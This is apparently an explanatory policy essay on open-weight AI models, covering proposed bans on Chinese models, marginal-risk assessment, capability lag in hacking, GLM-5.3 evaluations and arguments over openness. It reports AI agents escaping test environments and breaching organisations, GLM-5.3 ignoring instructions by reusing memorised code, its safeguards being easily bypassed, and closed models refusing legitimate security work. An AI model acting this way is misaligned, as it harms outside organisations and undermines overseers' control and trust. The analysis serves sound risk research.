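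Companies can, however, use a Chinese open model without sending users' data to China. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs the model only through approved American providers that keep the data separate. A ban that ignored where a model runs would treat an open model on an American server like an app that sends its data to China.

Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covers models derived from Chinese ones, such as Composer 2, which an American company built from Kimi K2.5. If it does, regulators would need a way to identify models that people had modified and renamed, which the House chairmen admit is difficult. If it doesn't, companies could avoid the ban with a little fine-tuning.

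A ban on hosting would affect the largest models most, since few customers have enough chips to run something like Kimi K3 themselves. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, warned that scaring the big cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive startups to "sketchier providers". He expected the government to issue vague warnings instead, creating enough legal risk to deter banks and other regulated companies while leaving the models available to everyone else. Later proposals, including public disclosure, look a lot like what he predicted.

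Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban because it would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite other countries to retaliate. It compares a ban with America's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. But the tariffs kept most of those cars out, whereas people can download model files without anything passing through a port. A ban might therefore harm honest businesses about as much as the tariffs do, but it would be much less effective against everyone else. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) rejects both a ban and doing nothing.

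If the aim is to slow Chinese developers, chip controls seem more promising. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right choke points. Large training runs are easier to obstruct than downloads, and the delays at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that chip controls and blocks on distillation have together had some effect. A more sceptical article on Just Security, a national security website, argues that such controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed while people all over the world are improving open models. It also warns that shutting down American open-weight development could leave other countries to build on Chinese technology.

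Many opponents of a ban want better American models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues on safety grounds that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or cede the global market to China. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting closed laboratories cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. The House chairmen, who accuse Chinese developers of training on American frontier models without permission, recommend a national programme that would give American developers public computing power and "lawful access" to those models for training.

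A better American model would attract companies that choose Chinese ones for their price, but it wouldn't protect anyone from criminals, who could use either country's models.

### Catastrophic risk and policy on openness

American, Chinese and European authorities have all acknowledged that AI could do enormous harm. The US Action Plan warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government-backed standards committee updated in 2025, lists loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. The EU's AI Act mentions similar dangers when it explains systemic risk.

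Their policies on openness are much further apart. The United States has been harsher towards closed models than open ones. It made Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to a model with private weights, then left models with published weights out of its tests. The government couldn't have forced Moonshot to take part, but it could have asked Nvidia and Meta. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross suggested another reason for leaving open models out when he said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also thought that any regulatory system would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials approved it.

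Five Democratic senators objected to part of this in August. They wanted permanent tests for the most advanced American models but warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" that would make Chinese models seem easier to get and more predictable. The Fable 5 order was such a restriction, and the next day Z.ai used it to advertise a Chinese model.

The Chinese government's warnings about AI don't seem to have reduced its enthusiasm for open source. If it limits releases, it may do so for reasons other than safety. Uren describes the rules under discussion as export restrictions, which could be meant to protect commercial secrets or gain leverage over foreign customers.

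The EU comes closest to regulating open models according to the danger they pose, because its exemption for open models doesn't cover the ones it considers most dangerous. But the EU also has less to lose from strict rules than China or the United States, since most of the capable open-weight models come from China and the rules would fall mainly on foreign companies. Özcan and colleagues compared the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom and found no common standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model. Without one, a developer barred from publishing a dangerous model in one country may be free to publish it from another, and people everywhere could then download it.

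## How much danger do open weights add?

Governments have no common standard for when a developer may publish a model, partly because people disagree about how much danger a release adds. Criminals can already buy hacking tools, search the web and try to trick closed models into helping them. The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the danger it adds to that. In most recent tests of hacking, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and one open model has completed several complex attacks in simulations. It is much less clear how many real attacks these models make possible. In biology, no published laboratory trial seems to have tested whether this year's models help people do the physical work.

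### Marginal risk, step by step

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known method, which assesses one threat at a time in six steps. The table applies these steps to a criminal gang that wants to break into companies' computers.

| Step | Question | Answer for the gang in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would attack whom, and how would the model help? | The gang uses a downloaded model to find security holes and write code that exploits them |
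| 2. Existing risk | What could the gang do without open models? | Hire hackers, buy tools, or try to get help from a closed model |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits such attacks? | Software updates, network monitoring, rewards for people who report bugs |
| 4. Added risk | How much more harm could the gang do with the open model? | Tests give some evidence, and real attacks give very little |
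| 5. New defences | How easily could defenders respond? | They can use the same models, but have to install fixes in time |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could change the answer? | How often closed models would have helped the gang, and how skilled its members are |

The danger open weights add depends heavily on what criminals could have done without them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find. That makes the added risk smaller than a long list of AI-discovered bugs would suggest. But skilled researchers are expensive, and most criminals can't do what they do. A model no more capable than a human expert could still add a lot of danger if it cost only a few dollars to run.

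Publishing a model's weights adds little danger if the gang could have tricked an equally capable closed model into giving the same help. It adds more if the closed model would have refused, or if its developer would have noticed the gang and suspended its account.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to say how much risk open models added for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The research is still thin. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that most evaluations don't compare models systematically with what was already available. (The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote this framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.)

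The method can also make a series of releases look safer than it is, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues called comparison with existing models a moving target. If ten releases in a row each raised the danger by only 5%, the danger would end up 63% higher. Assessors could catch this by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date, such as the start of 2025.

Marginal risk covers only the danger that publishing adds. Someone deciding whether to publish a model would also have to weigh the downsides of keeping it closed, such as more concentrated power.

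Some of the best-documented harm from open weights so far involves image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The danger added by openness is fairly clear here, because a closed service can block such requests and ban the people who make them. Casper and colleagues also mention language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but their existence doesn't show how much anyone has achieved with them.

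### How far open models trail closed ones

To measure the capability lag, testers give an open model a set of tasks, find a closed model that did about as well, and count the months between their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, does this for hacking. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest usually need someone with more than ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

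AISI also tested longer attacks on simulated company networks. One simulation has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has less confidence in this comparison because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble sticking to a long plan.

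The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for hacking and found that the model's overall abilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In September, CAISI estimated that the next model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

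| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from 2024 and 2025 cited by Casper and colleagues, one from the research group Epoch AI | General | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
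| Mozilla, September 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3, September 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |

These organisations used different tests, so a difference of a month or two between rows doesn't mean much. AISI ran similar tests both times, so comparing its two rows is more informative, and the comparison suggests that open models have been catching up in hacking.

A lag measured this way describes the past, and AISI warned in July that its results couldn't predict whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on one test.

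### What defenders can do with four months

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders at first, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

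But after defenders find a flaw, somebody still has to write a fix, and every user has to install it. Suppose it takes a month to write the fix, and after that half of the users who still need it install it every two months. If an open model that can exploit the flaw comes out four months after defenders found it, about 35% of users will still be exposed. If the model comes out after seven months, 12.5% will be. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether the lag is four months or seven.

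Even if open models always stay four months behind closed ones, each new hacking ability will be scarce for only four months. During that time, only the closed developer's customers have it, and the developer can choose who they are. Then somebody publishes an open model with the same ability, and people can keep copies of it forever. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital needs a model that can beat the hospital's defences, and the existence of a better model matters only if the hospital is using it.

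Open models can also make the same attack cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' listed prices, a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers worried about this when GLM-5.2 came out. Defenders pay the same lower prices, but they have to find and fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one.

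### What tests of GLM-5.3 found

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai claimed that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model.

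Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models like Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes two kinds of test, both on isolated systems. The model worked alone in the automated tests and with human security researchers in the others.

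ExploitBench, an automated test, measures whether a model can turn flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a harder test that Anthropic built, the model had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Mythos managed 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero. GLM-5.3 therefore seems well ahead of other open models at this kind of work, so its results are weak evidence about open weights in general.

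In one session, GLM-5.3 worked with human researchers to look for unknown flaws. It found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer when its user visited a malicious web page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two flaws that were already public. The attack took eight hours to build, required 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

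Attacks on flaws that have already been fixed may be the bigger problem for ordinary users. Software companies usually publish some information about a flaw when they fix it, and many users take weeks to install the update. If a model can turn that information into an attack overnight, those users are exposed for most of those weeks.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This matters for marginal risk because it suggests that an attacker couldn't easily have got the same help from Claude. Other techniques might still work on Claude, and other closed models might have safeguards that are easier to get past.

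Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Z.ai and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock-market listing. It also designed one of the main tests. But it acknowledges that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too.

Even if every number is right, Anthropic's trials mostly show what security researchers can do with GLM-5.3. To estimate the added danger, we would also need to know how long the same researchers would have taken with an older open model or with no model, and how much a beginner could do.

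Other testers have confirmed parts of Anthropic's assessment. CAISI, which doesn't sell models, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once. The Straits Times reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical.

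Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 often reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. GLM-5.3's scores on such tests may therefore overstate its ability to discover new flaws. But a memorised attack can still work on anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

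*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a reassuring result from a joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 was the strongest open model at hacking before GLM-5.3, since CAISI had found that it outperformed GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 failed every task in Anthropic's harder test and GLM-5.3 didn't, so the July result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

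A better reason for caution is that simulations are easier than real attacks. AISI's networks have no security staff working to stop the intruder, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. A well-defended company might catch an AI agent halfway through an attack that the agent could finish in a test. But many small companies and public bodies have nobody watching their networks, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

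The full GLM-5.3 also takes a lot of computing power to run. Tse and colleagues think this means the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. But they add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for people who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, carried out the best-known AI cyberattack of 2026, the July breach of Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya explains that the agents reached the internet through a flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with code. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models were involved.

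Anthropic, another closed developer, had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had reached the internet during outside companies' tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

These incidents show that a developer's own agents can attack people even when its weights are private. They are weaker evidence on whether publishing weights adds danger. The companies had tested capable hacking agents without containing them properly, and an open-weight developer or anyone who downloads its model could make the same mistake.

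The defenders' experience is better evidence for open models. The Next Web reported that investigators turned to GLM-5.2 after closed American models refused to help. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, gave a slightly different explanation in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, saying that Hugging Face used open models because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Rathle doesn't work for Hugging Face, so his account is second-hand. A closed developer could loosen refusals for security professionals if those were the problem, but it would have to admit more defenders to its restricted programmes if the problem was access.

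Mishcon de Reya says closed models regularly refuse security professionals' requests to analyse live attack tools, or to simulate an attack on a client that has agreed to it in writing. It says running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work, though the firm would prefer tiered access to closed models with real accountability.

Tiered access would probably have helped Hugging Face only if a developer had approved its staff before the attack, because people dealing with an intruder in their network don't want to stop and apply for access. It would also have meant sending evidence to an outside company, possibly the one whose agents were attacking.

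Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". They do by definition give their developers less control, but whether they make people less safe also depends on what defenders do with them. The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help defenders, though one case can't show that this outweighs the help attackers get.

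### Would an open model help someone make a biological weapon?

Making a biological weapon involves physical work in a laboratory, so a model's score on a written biology test is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. A better test is to give some beginners an AI model, give others only the internet, and compare how they do in the laboratory. Researchers call any improvement from using the model "uplift".

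*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports what appears to be the only published randomised trial of this kind. Its 153 participants attempted tasks resembling the work of producing a virus. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

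That trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with models from 2026. There also seems to be no published comparison between beginners using an open model without safeguards and beginners using a closed model with them. That comparison would come closest to measuring marginal risk.

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared the model's potential for biological misuse with that of other open and closed models. The tests did not involve beginners working in a laboratory, however, and OpenAI was judging its own product. Open models have also improved a great deal since then.

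The 2026 evidence is mostly about whether models refuse requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. This means people can get answers more easily, but the finding doesn't show that the answers are correct or that a beginner could use them.

The uncertainty matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, because four months' warning is little use if biological defences take years to build, as Amodei argues. The tests so far don't establish that any current model provides much uplift.

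### Safeguards that might survive release

A safeguard makes an open model safer only if it still works after someone has tried to remove it. Most current safeguards don't survive a determined attempt. Tse and colleagues cite research suggesting that this problem gets worse as models get bigger, because removing the safeguards from a bigger model increases its dangerous abilities by more.

Filtering the training data is one of the most promising alternatives. If a developer removes dangerous material before training, the model may never learn it, leaving no hidden knowledge for someone to uncover later. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data have resisted tampering far better than models patched after training, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

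Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also threw out many harmless documents. They think filtering works best when developers remove material on a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as writing toxic text. This may help explain why some attempts to filter biology have succeeded and OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss didn't, but the attempts are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much they filtered.

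Filtering is harder for frontier models. A developer has to find dangerous material in many languages, and a larger model might learn from the few documents that the filter misses. The developer may discover the problem only after an expensive training run and have to start again. A model might also work out something dangerous from harmless documents. Filtering limits only what the model knows, so it may not stop the model from using dangerous information that someone supplies.

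Modular training would avoid some of this waste. The developer would train the model so that selected abilities were stored in separate parts, then leave those parts out of the published version. It could keep a virology module for approved researchers, for example, without training a second model. But according to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far made modular training work only at small scale.

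Other ideas look weaker or further off. "Unlearning" means training a finished model to forget something, but it has often only hidden the knowledge, and researchers have recovered it with little effort. Some researchers want to encrypt models or tie them to particular chips so that only authorised people can run or change them. Nobody has demonstrated this with a frontier model, and it would take away much of what makes open weights useful.

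Since none of these safeguards is reliable, Tse and colleagues, like Seger and colleagues, want developers to judge a model as if someone had already removed its safeguards. Developers would then sort the model into one of three zones. They could publish a green-zone model, whose risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify it. They would release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. An open model would enter a more dangerous zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

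This is a sensible standard, and a leading open-weight developer helped to write it. But Tse and colleagues cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, and Z.ai was describing its own product. The two-week delay gave defenders a little more time, but after that anyone could download a model that refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Under the framework, full release was justified only if the risk would be broadly acceptable without any safeguards, and the framework includes no measurements to show that.

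### Facts that nobody has measured

Nobody knows how many real attacks depend on open weights. The developer of a closed model can count the accounts it suspends for misuse, but nobody tracks what people do with a downloaded model, and the victim of an attack often can't tell which model the attacker used. The lack of a known catastrophe is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if investigators could identify the models used in ordinary attacks.

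It's also unclear what attackers would do if the best open models weren't available. Some would get the same help from a closed model or an older open one, and others would give up. Marginal risk depends on how many people are in each group, which tests of a model's abilities can't measure.

Disputes over whether openness favours attackers or defenders have a similar problem. To settle them for hacking, someone would have to compare the damage attackers did using open models with the damage defenders prevented by using them to fix flaws. The 10,000 flaws from Project Glasswing don't answer the question, because a closed model found them and the figure doesn't measure how many users have installed fixes.

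Researchers know even less about loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse because they found no substantial evidence for including it. Nobody has measured whether the difficulty of stopping a runaway open model outweighs what outside safety researchers learn from open weights.

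## Why does fear of AI not settle the question of openness?

Someone deciding whether developers should publish powerful models has to compare a future where the weights are public with one where they are private. They can't work out which is worse from their overall estimate of the danger from AI. A person who finds both futures terrifying can prefer either one, and so can a person who thinks both are fairly safe.

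### Two people who are equally afraid

In a simple model, let a be the chance of catastrophe that remains whatever developers do about openness, b the chance that release adds, and c the chance that closure adds, for example because a company seizes power using AI that nobody else has. The total risk is a + b with release and a + c with closure. Someone who only wants to avoid catastrophe prefers closure if b is larger than c, however large a is, because a is part of both totals.

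The table gives invented figures for two people, Ana and Ben.

| | Risk either way (a) | Added by release (b) | Added by closure (c) | Total with release | Total with closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12% | 6% | 2% | 18% | 14% |
| Ben | 12% | 2% | 6% | 14% | 18% |

Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 14% if powerful models are closed and 18% if they are released, while Ben gives the same two figures the other way round. Ana therefore wants the models closed, and Ben wants them released. If a pollster asks how likely a catastrophe is, and both think release and closure are equally likely, both will answer 16%. If every figure were a tenth as large, both would answer 1.6% and still disagree about openness. To predict their views on openness, the pollster would have to ask each of them for two estimates, one assuming release and one assuming closure.

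CSET quotes Yann LeCun making this comparison. He claims that proprietary AI systems will soon control everyone's "digital diet" and pose considerably greater short-term dangers than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. According to Field, LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. Konwinski takes the danger far more seriously, but both men side with Ben.

### What the model leaves out

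Open models also have benefits, such as lower prices and freer research. Suppose Ana and Ben both think these are worth one extra percentage point of risk. With the original figures, Ana prefers closure, because release adds four points more risk than closure does. If their estimates were a tenth as large, the difference for Ana would be only 0.4 points, and she would prefer release. Ben prefers release in both cases.

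So fear does matter once people count the benefits of openness. Those who think the danger is tiny have little reason to give them up, while those who think it is large could favour openness or restrictions. This would explain why almost all the organisations that asked the NTIA for restrictions in 2024 were safety non-profits, even if most worried people wanted no restrictions.

The model also adds the risks together, which assumes they can't overlap. If they are independent, the world avoids catastrophe under release only by escaping both a and b, and under closure only by escaping both a and c. The difference between the two totals is then (1 − a) × (b − c), which for Ana is about 3.5 points instead of 4. If she thought a was 90%, the difference would be only 0.4 points. She would still prefer closure but would have much less reason to campaign for it. This may be part of why MIRI, which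 thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome of building superhuman AI, concentrates on stopping training.

The risks may not be independent either. Greenblatt hopes that open weights will help outside researchers prevent an AI takeover. If they do, releasing them would reduce a.

Finally, Ana and Ben have only two options: a few powerful laboratories or unrestricted release. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that this choice partly explains why people with the same goals are reaching very different conclusions. They propose well-funded public-interest institutions that would do frontier research, train experts to advise governments, and give trusted researchers access to models' internals. Companies already give some outsiders access, but Asawa and Gonzalez don't consider this access impartial while the companies decide who gets it and what the outsiders may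 study.

If Ana and Ben each thought such an institution would add only 1.5 points of risk, both would prefer it to their first choice. But it would be expensive, and Asawa and Gonzalez want governments, industry and philanthropists to guarantee its funding permanently, because they think the need for money turned earlier idealistic laboratories into commercial ones.

### Nick Bostrom's analysis

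The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much fuller comparison in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote it before powerful language models existed, and by openness he mostly meant publishing code and research. He divided the danger of very advanced AI into two problems. The control problem is how to design systems that do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good.

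Bostrom thinks openness makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to make it safe. It can wait if it has a long lead, but if its rivals have the same algorithms, someone less careful may overtake it. A safety measure that made its system run a hundred times slower would create the same problem. Open models are now only about four months behind, so a developer that paused for six might find that anyone could download a model as good as its own.

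Openness can also help with control, because outsiders may notice dangers that the developers missed. Bostrom points out that it's easier to fool yourself about a system's safety than about its abilities, since you get more feedback about what it can do.

On the political problem, he accepts that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as one reason for founding OpenAI. But who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms but computing power is scarce, those who are already rich and powerful have the advantage. If ideas are scarce, openness helps small groups, and one of them might take control.

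Bostrom gives a formula for the second case. Suppose advanced AI needs three new ideas, and a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each one, while a team of ten has about a 9.6% chance. If everyone works in secret and has to find all three, the team is about 870 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. That advantage falls to less than ten times if everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing.

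He also worries about a world with many independent AI powers. If some future weapon were cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against, somebody would probably use it, and fewer powers might agree more easily to prevent that. He tentatively concludes that closer competition seems to increase existential risk on both problems, although he counts outside safety research as an important benefit of openness.

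Two people could agree with all of this and still disagree about openness, because Bostrom's conclusion depends on how much weight future generations get. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who mainly cares about people alive today has a strong reason to want advanced AI sooner, if it could greatly extend their lives. They also have more reason to want the benefits shared, because going from nothing to a small share of an enormously rich future would help someone much more than going from a small share to a large one. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about reducing the risk of extinction, even if that meant waiting longer for advanced AI.

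### Which catastrophe people fear most

In *Clopen AI*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016) noted that the safety community was divided. Many people feared that one organisation would control advanced AI, and many others feared what would happen if everyone could use it. These fears explain much of the dispute over openness. Konwinski defends open models because he worries about a few companies deciding who can work at the frontier. Seger and colleagues worry about misuse and would withhold the most dangerous models.

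But people with the same fear often disagree about openness. The writer David Evan Harris, whom CSET also quotes, thinks it's important that no single entity be AI's gatekeeper, yet he opposes open release because he doesn't think anyone can contain the risk yet. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he finds misuse the more troubling danger of open weights, but he wouldn't campaign against them.

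People also don't always base their arguments about openness on the risk they fear most. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian MPs that he was worried about loss of control, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But when he asked whether certain models should be open-source, his example was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon of unprecedented power.

CSET found that people who share a broader priority, such as safety, also disagree about openness. Some people who put safety first like open models because more people can find their flaws, while others dislike them because anyone can remove the safeguards. CSET suggests that when the effects of openness are hard to measure, people judge it by its benefits or risks in the area they care about most.

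### Trust and attitudes to central control

*The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, an article from the Spanish business school IESE, says that opponents of openness imply that only certain people and companies can be trusted with the technology. Someone who doesn't trust those people and companies will think closure adds more risk. Supporters of openness have to trust strangers instead, or at least expect that others could stop the dangerous ones.

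Distrust of officials can have the same effect. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026), critics complained that American plans for reviewing models involved classified tests, with no written standards and no right of appeal. Companies couldn't easily refuse, because the government might retaliate and business customers might avoid any model that hadn't passed. Someone who expects official control of AI to work this way has a good reason to want open weights, which officials can't recall after release.

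Distrust doesn't explain the position of pause advocates. Scher and colleagues distrust the laboratories too, but they conclude that nobody should build superintelligent AI.

Surveys give the explanation mixed support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to support regulation, and those who trusted companies to develop it safely were less likely to. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that trust in governments, companies or other bodies didn't predict whether people supported developing AI. Neither result is about open weights, and someone could want strict regulation of closed laboratories because they don't trust them.

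Attitudes to central control may be more fundamental than trust in any particular institution. Chatham House, a British think tank that does not sell AI models, argues that AI developed privately by companies would centralise control in an unwelcome way. But general political values do not reliably predict views on openness either. A sympathetic essay, *The realpolitik AI*, claims that many people in the Pause AI movement normally favour open source and new technology and make an exception for AI, though this is only one writer's impression.

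Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider central control the main disagreement over openness, but they left the competing political philosophies of safety and ethics researchers out of their study. Even specialists in AI risk haven't settled the matter. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says that some plans for governing AI would centralise its development, but that nobody has analysed the idea in enough detail.

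### Whether a restriction would work

An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that a new divide in AI policy separates people who are optimistic about regulation from people who are sceptical of it. According to the article, the splits between left and right and between populists and the establishment cannot fully explain the disagreements.

In the model, Ana wants closure because she thinks it would avoid six points of risk and add two. Suppose she learns that most attackers would get the weights anyway, from another country or a thief, so closure would avoid only a quarter of that risk, or 1.5 points. It would still add two points if law-abiding researchers and small companies lost their access. She should now oppose closure, even though she is no less afraid of misuse. This is close to Gomes's argument that restrictions would push people towards unauthorised tools and foreign suppliers.

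Konwinski's position is harder to explain this way. He worries about concentrated power, and he has more reason to worry when restrictions work well. If weights leaked widely despite the restrictions, he would have much less to fear.

People can also trust regulation in general but reject a particular form of it. Lawfare gives the example of Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission. He supports the idea of a body to govern AI, but he is sceptical of licences for large developers because the companies could capture the agency that grants the licences.

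### When people would stop releasing models

CSET notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening more dangerous ones in future. Ben could be one of them. He puts b at 2% and c at 6% for current models, but he might put b at 15% and c at 10% for models that could automate AI research. He would then, without having changed his mind, want developers to publish the current models and keep the later ones closed.

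This explains Dean Ball's position better than his general level of fear does. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he says he isn't a "doomer", is sceptical of existential risk, and opposes pauses and bans on AI development. But in July 2026 he wrote that frontier models were getting close to being too dangerous to publish.

Other people care more about how far open models lag behind closed ones than about any fixed level of ability. In the forum post *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, the author worries more about power grabs by AI systems inside influential institutions than about open models that go rogue on the internet. The author was content for open models to trail by a year or two, which the post gave as the lag at the time. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the author would require developers to delay releasing the weights so that others could prepare. The lag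 is now closer to four months, so the same principle could justify a delay today.

Greenblatt would probably accept the release of some models that Özcan and colleagues would keep from the public. Thresholds don't explain why people disagree like this about the same model. The explanation lies in what each of them thinks release and closure would do.

Bostrom thought openness was less risky early on, because other people would probably have made the same discoveries by the time AI became dangerous. But he saw another problem with being open only at first. If a developer can stop being open whenever it likes, as OpenAI did, its early openness isn't a credible promise to share the benefits later.

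### Money and national interest

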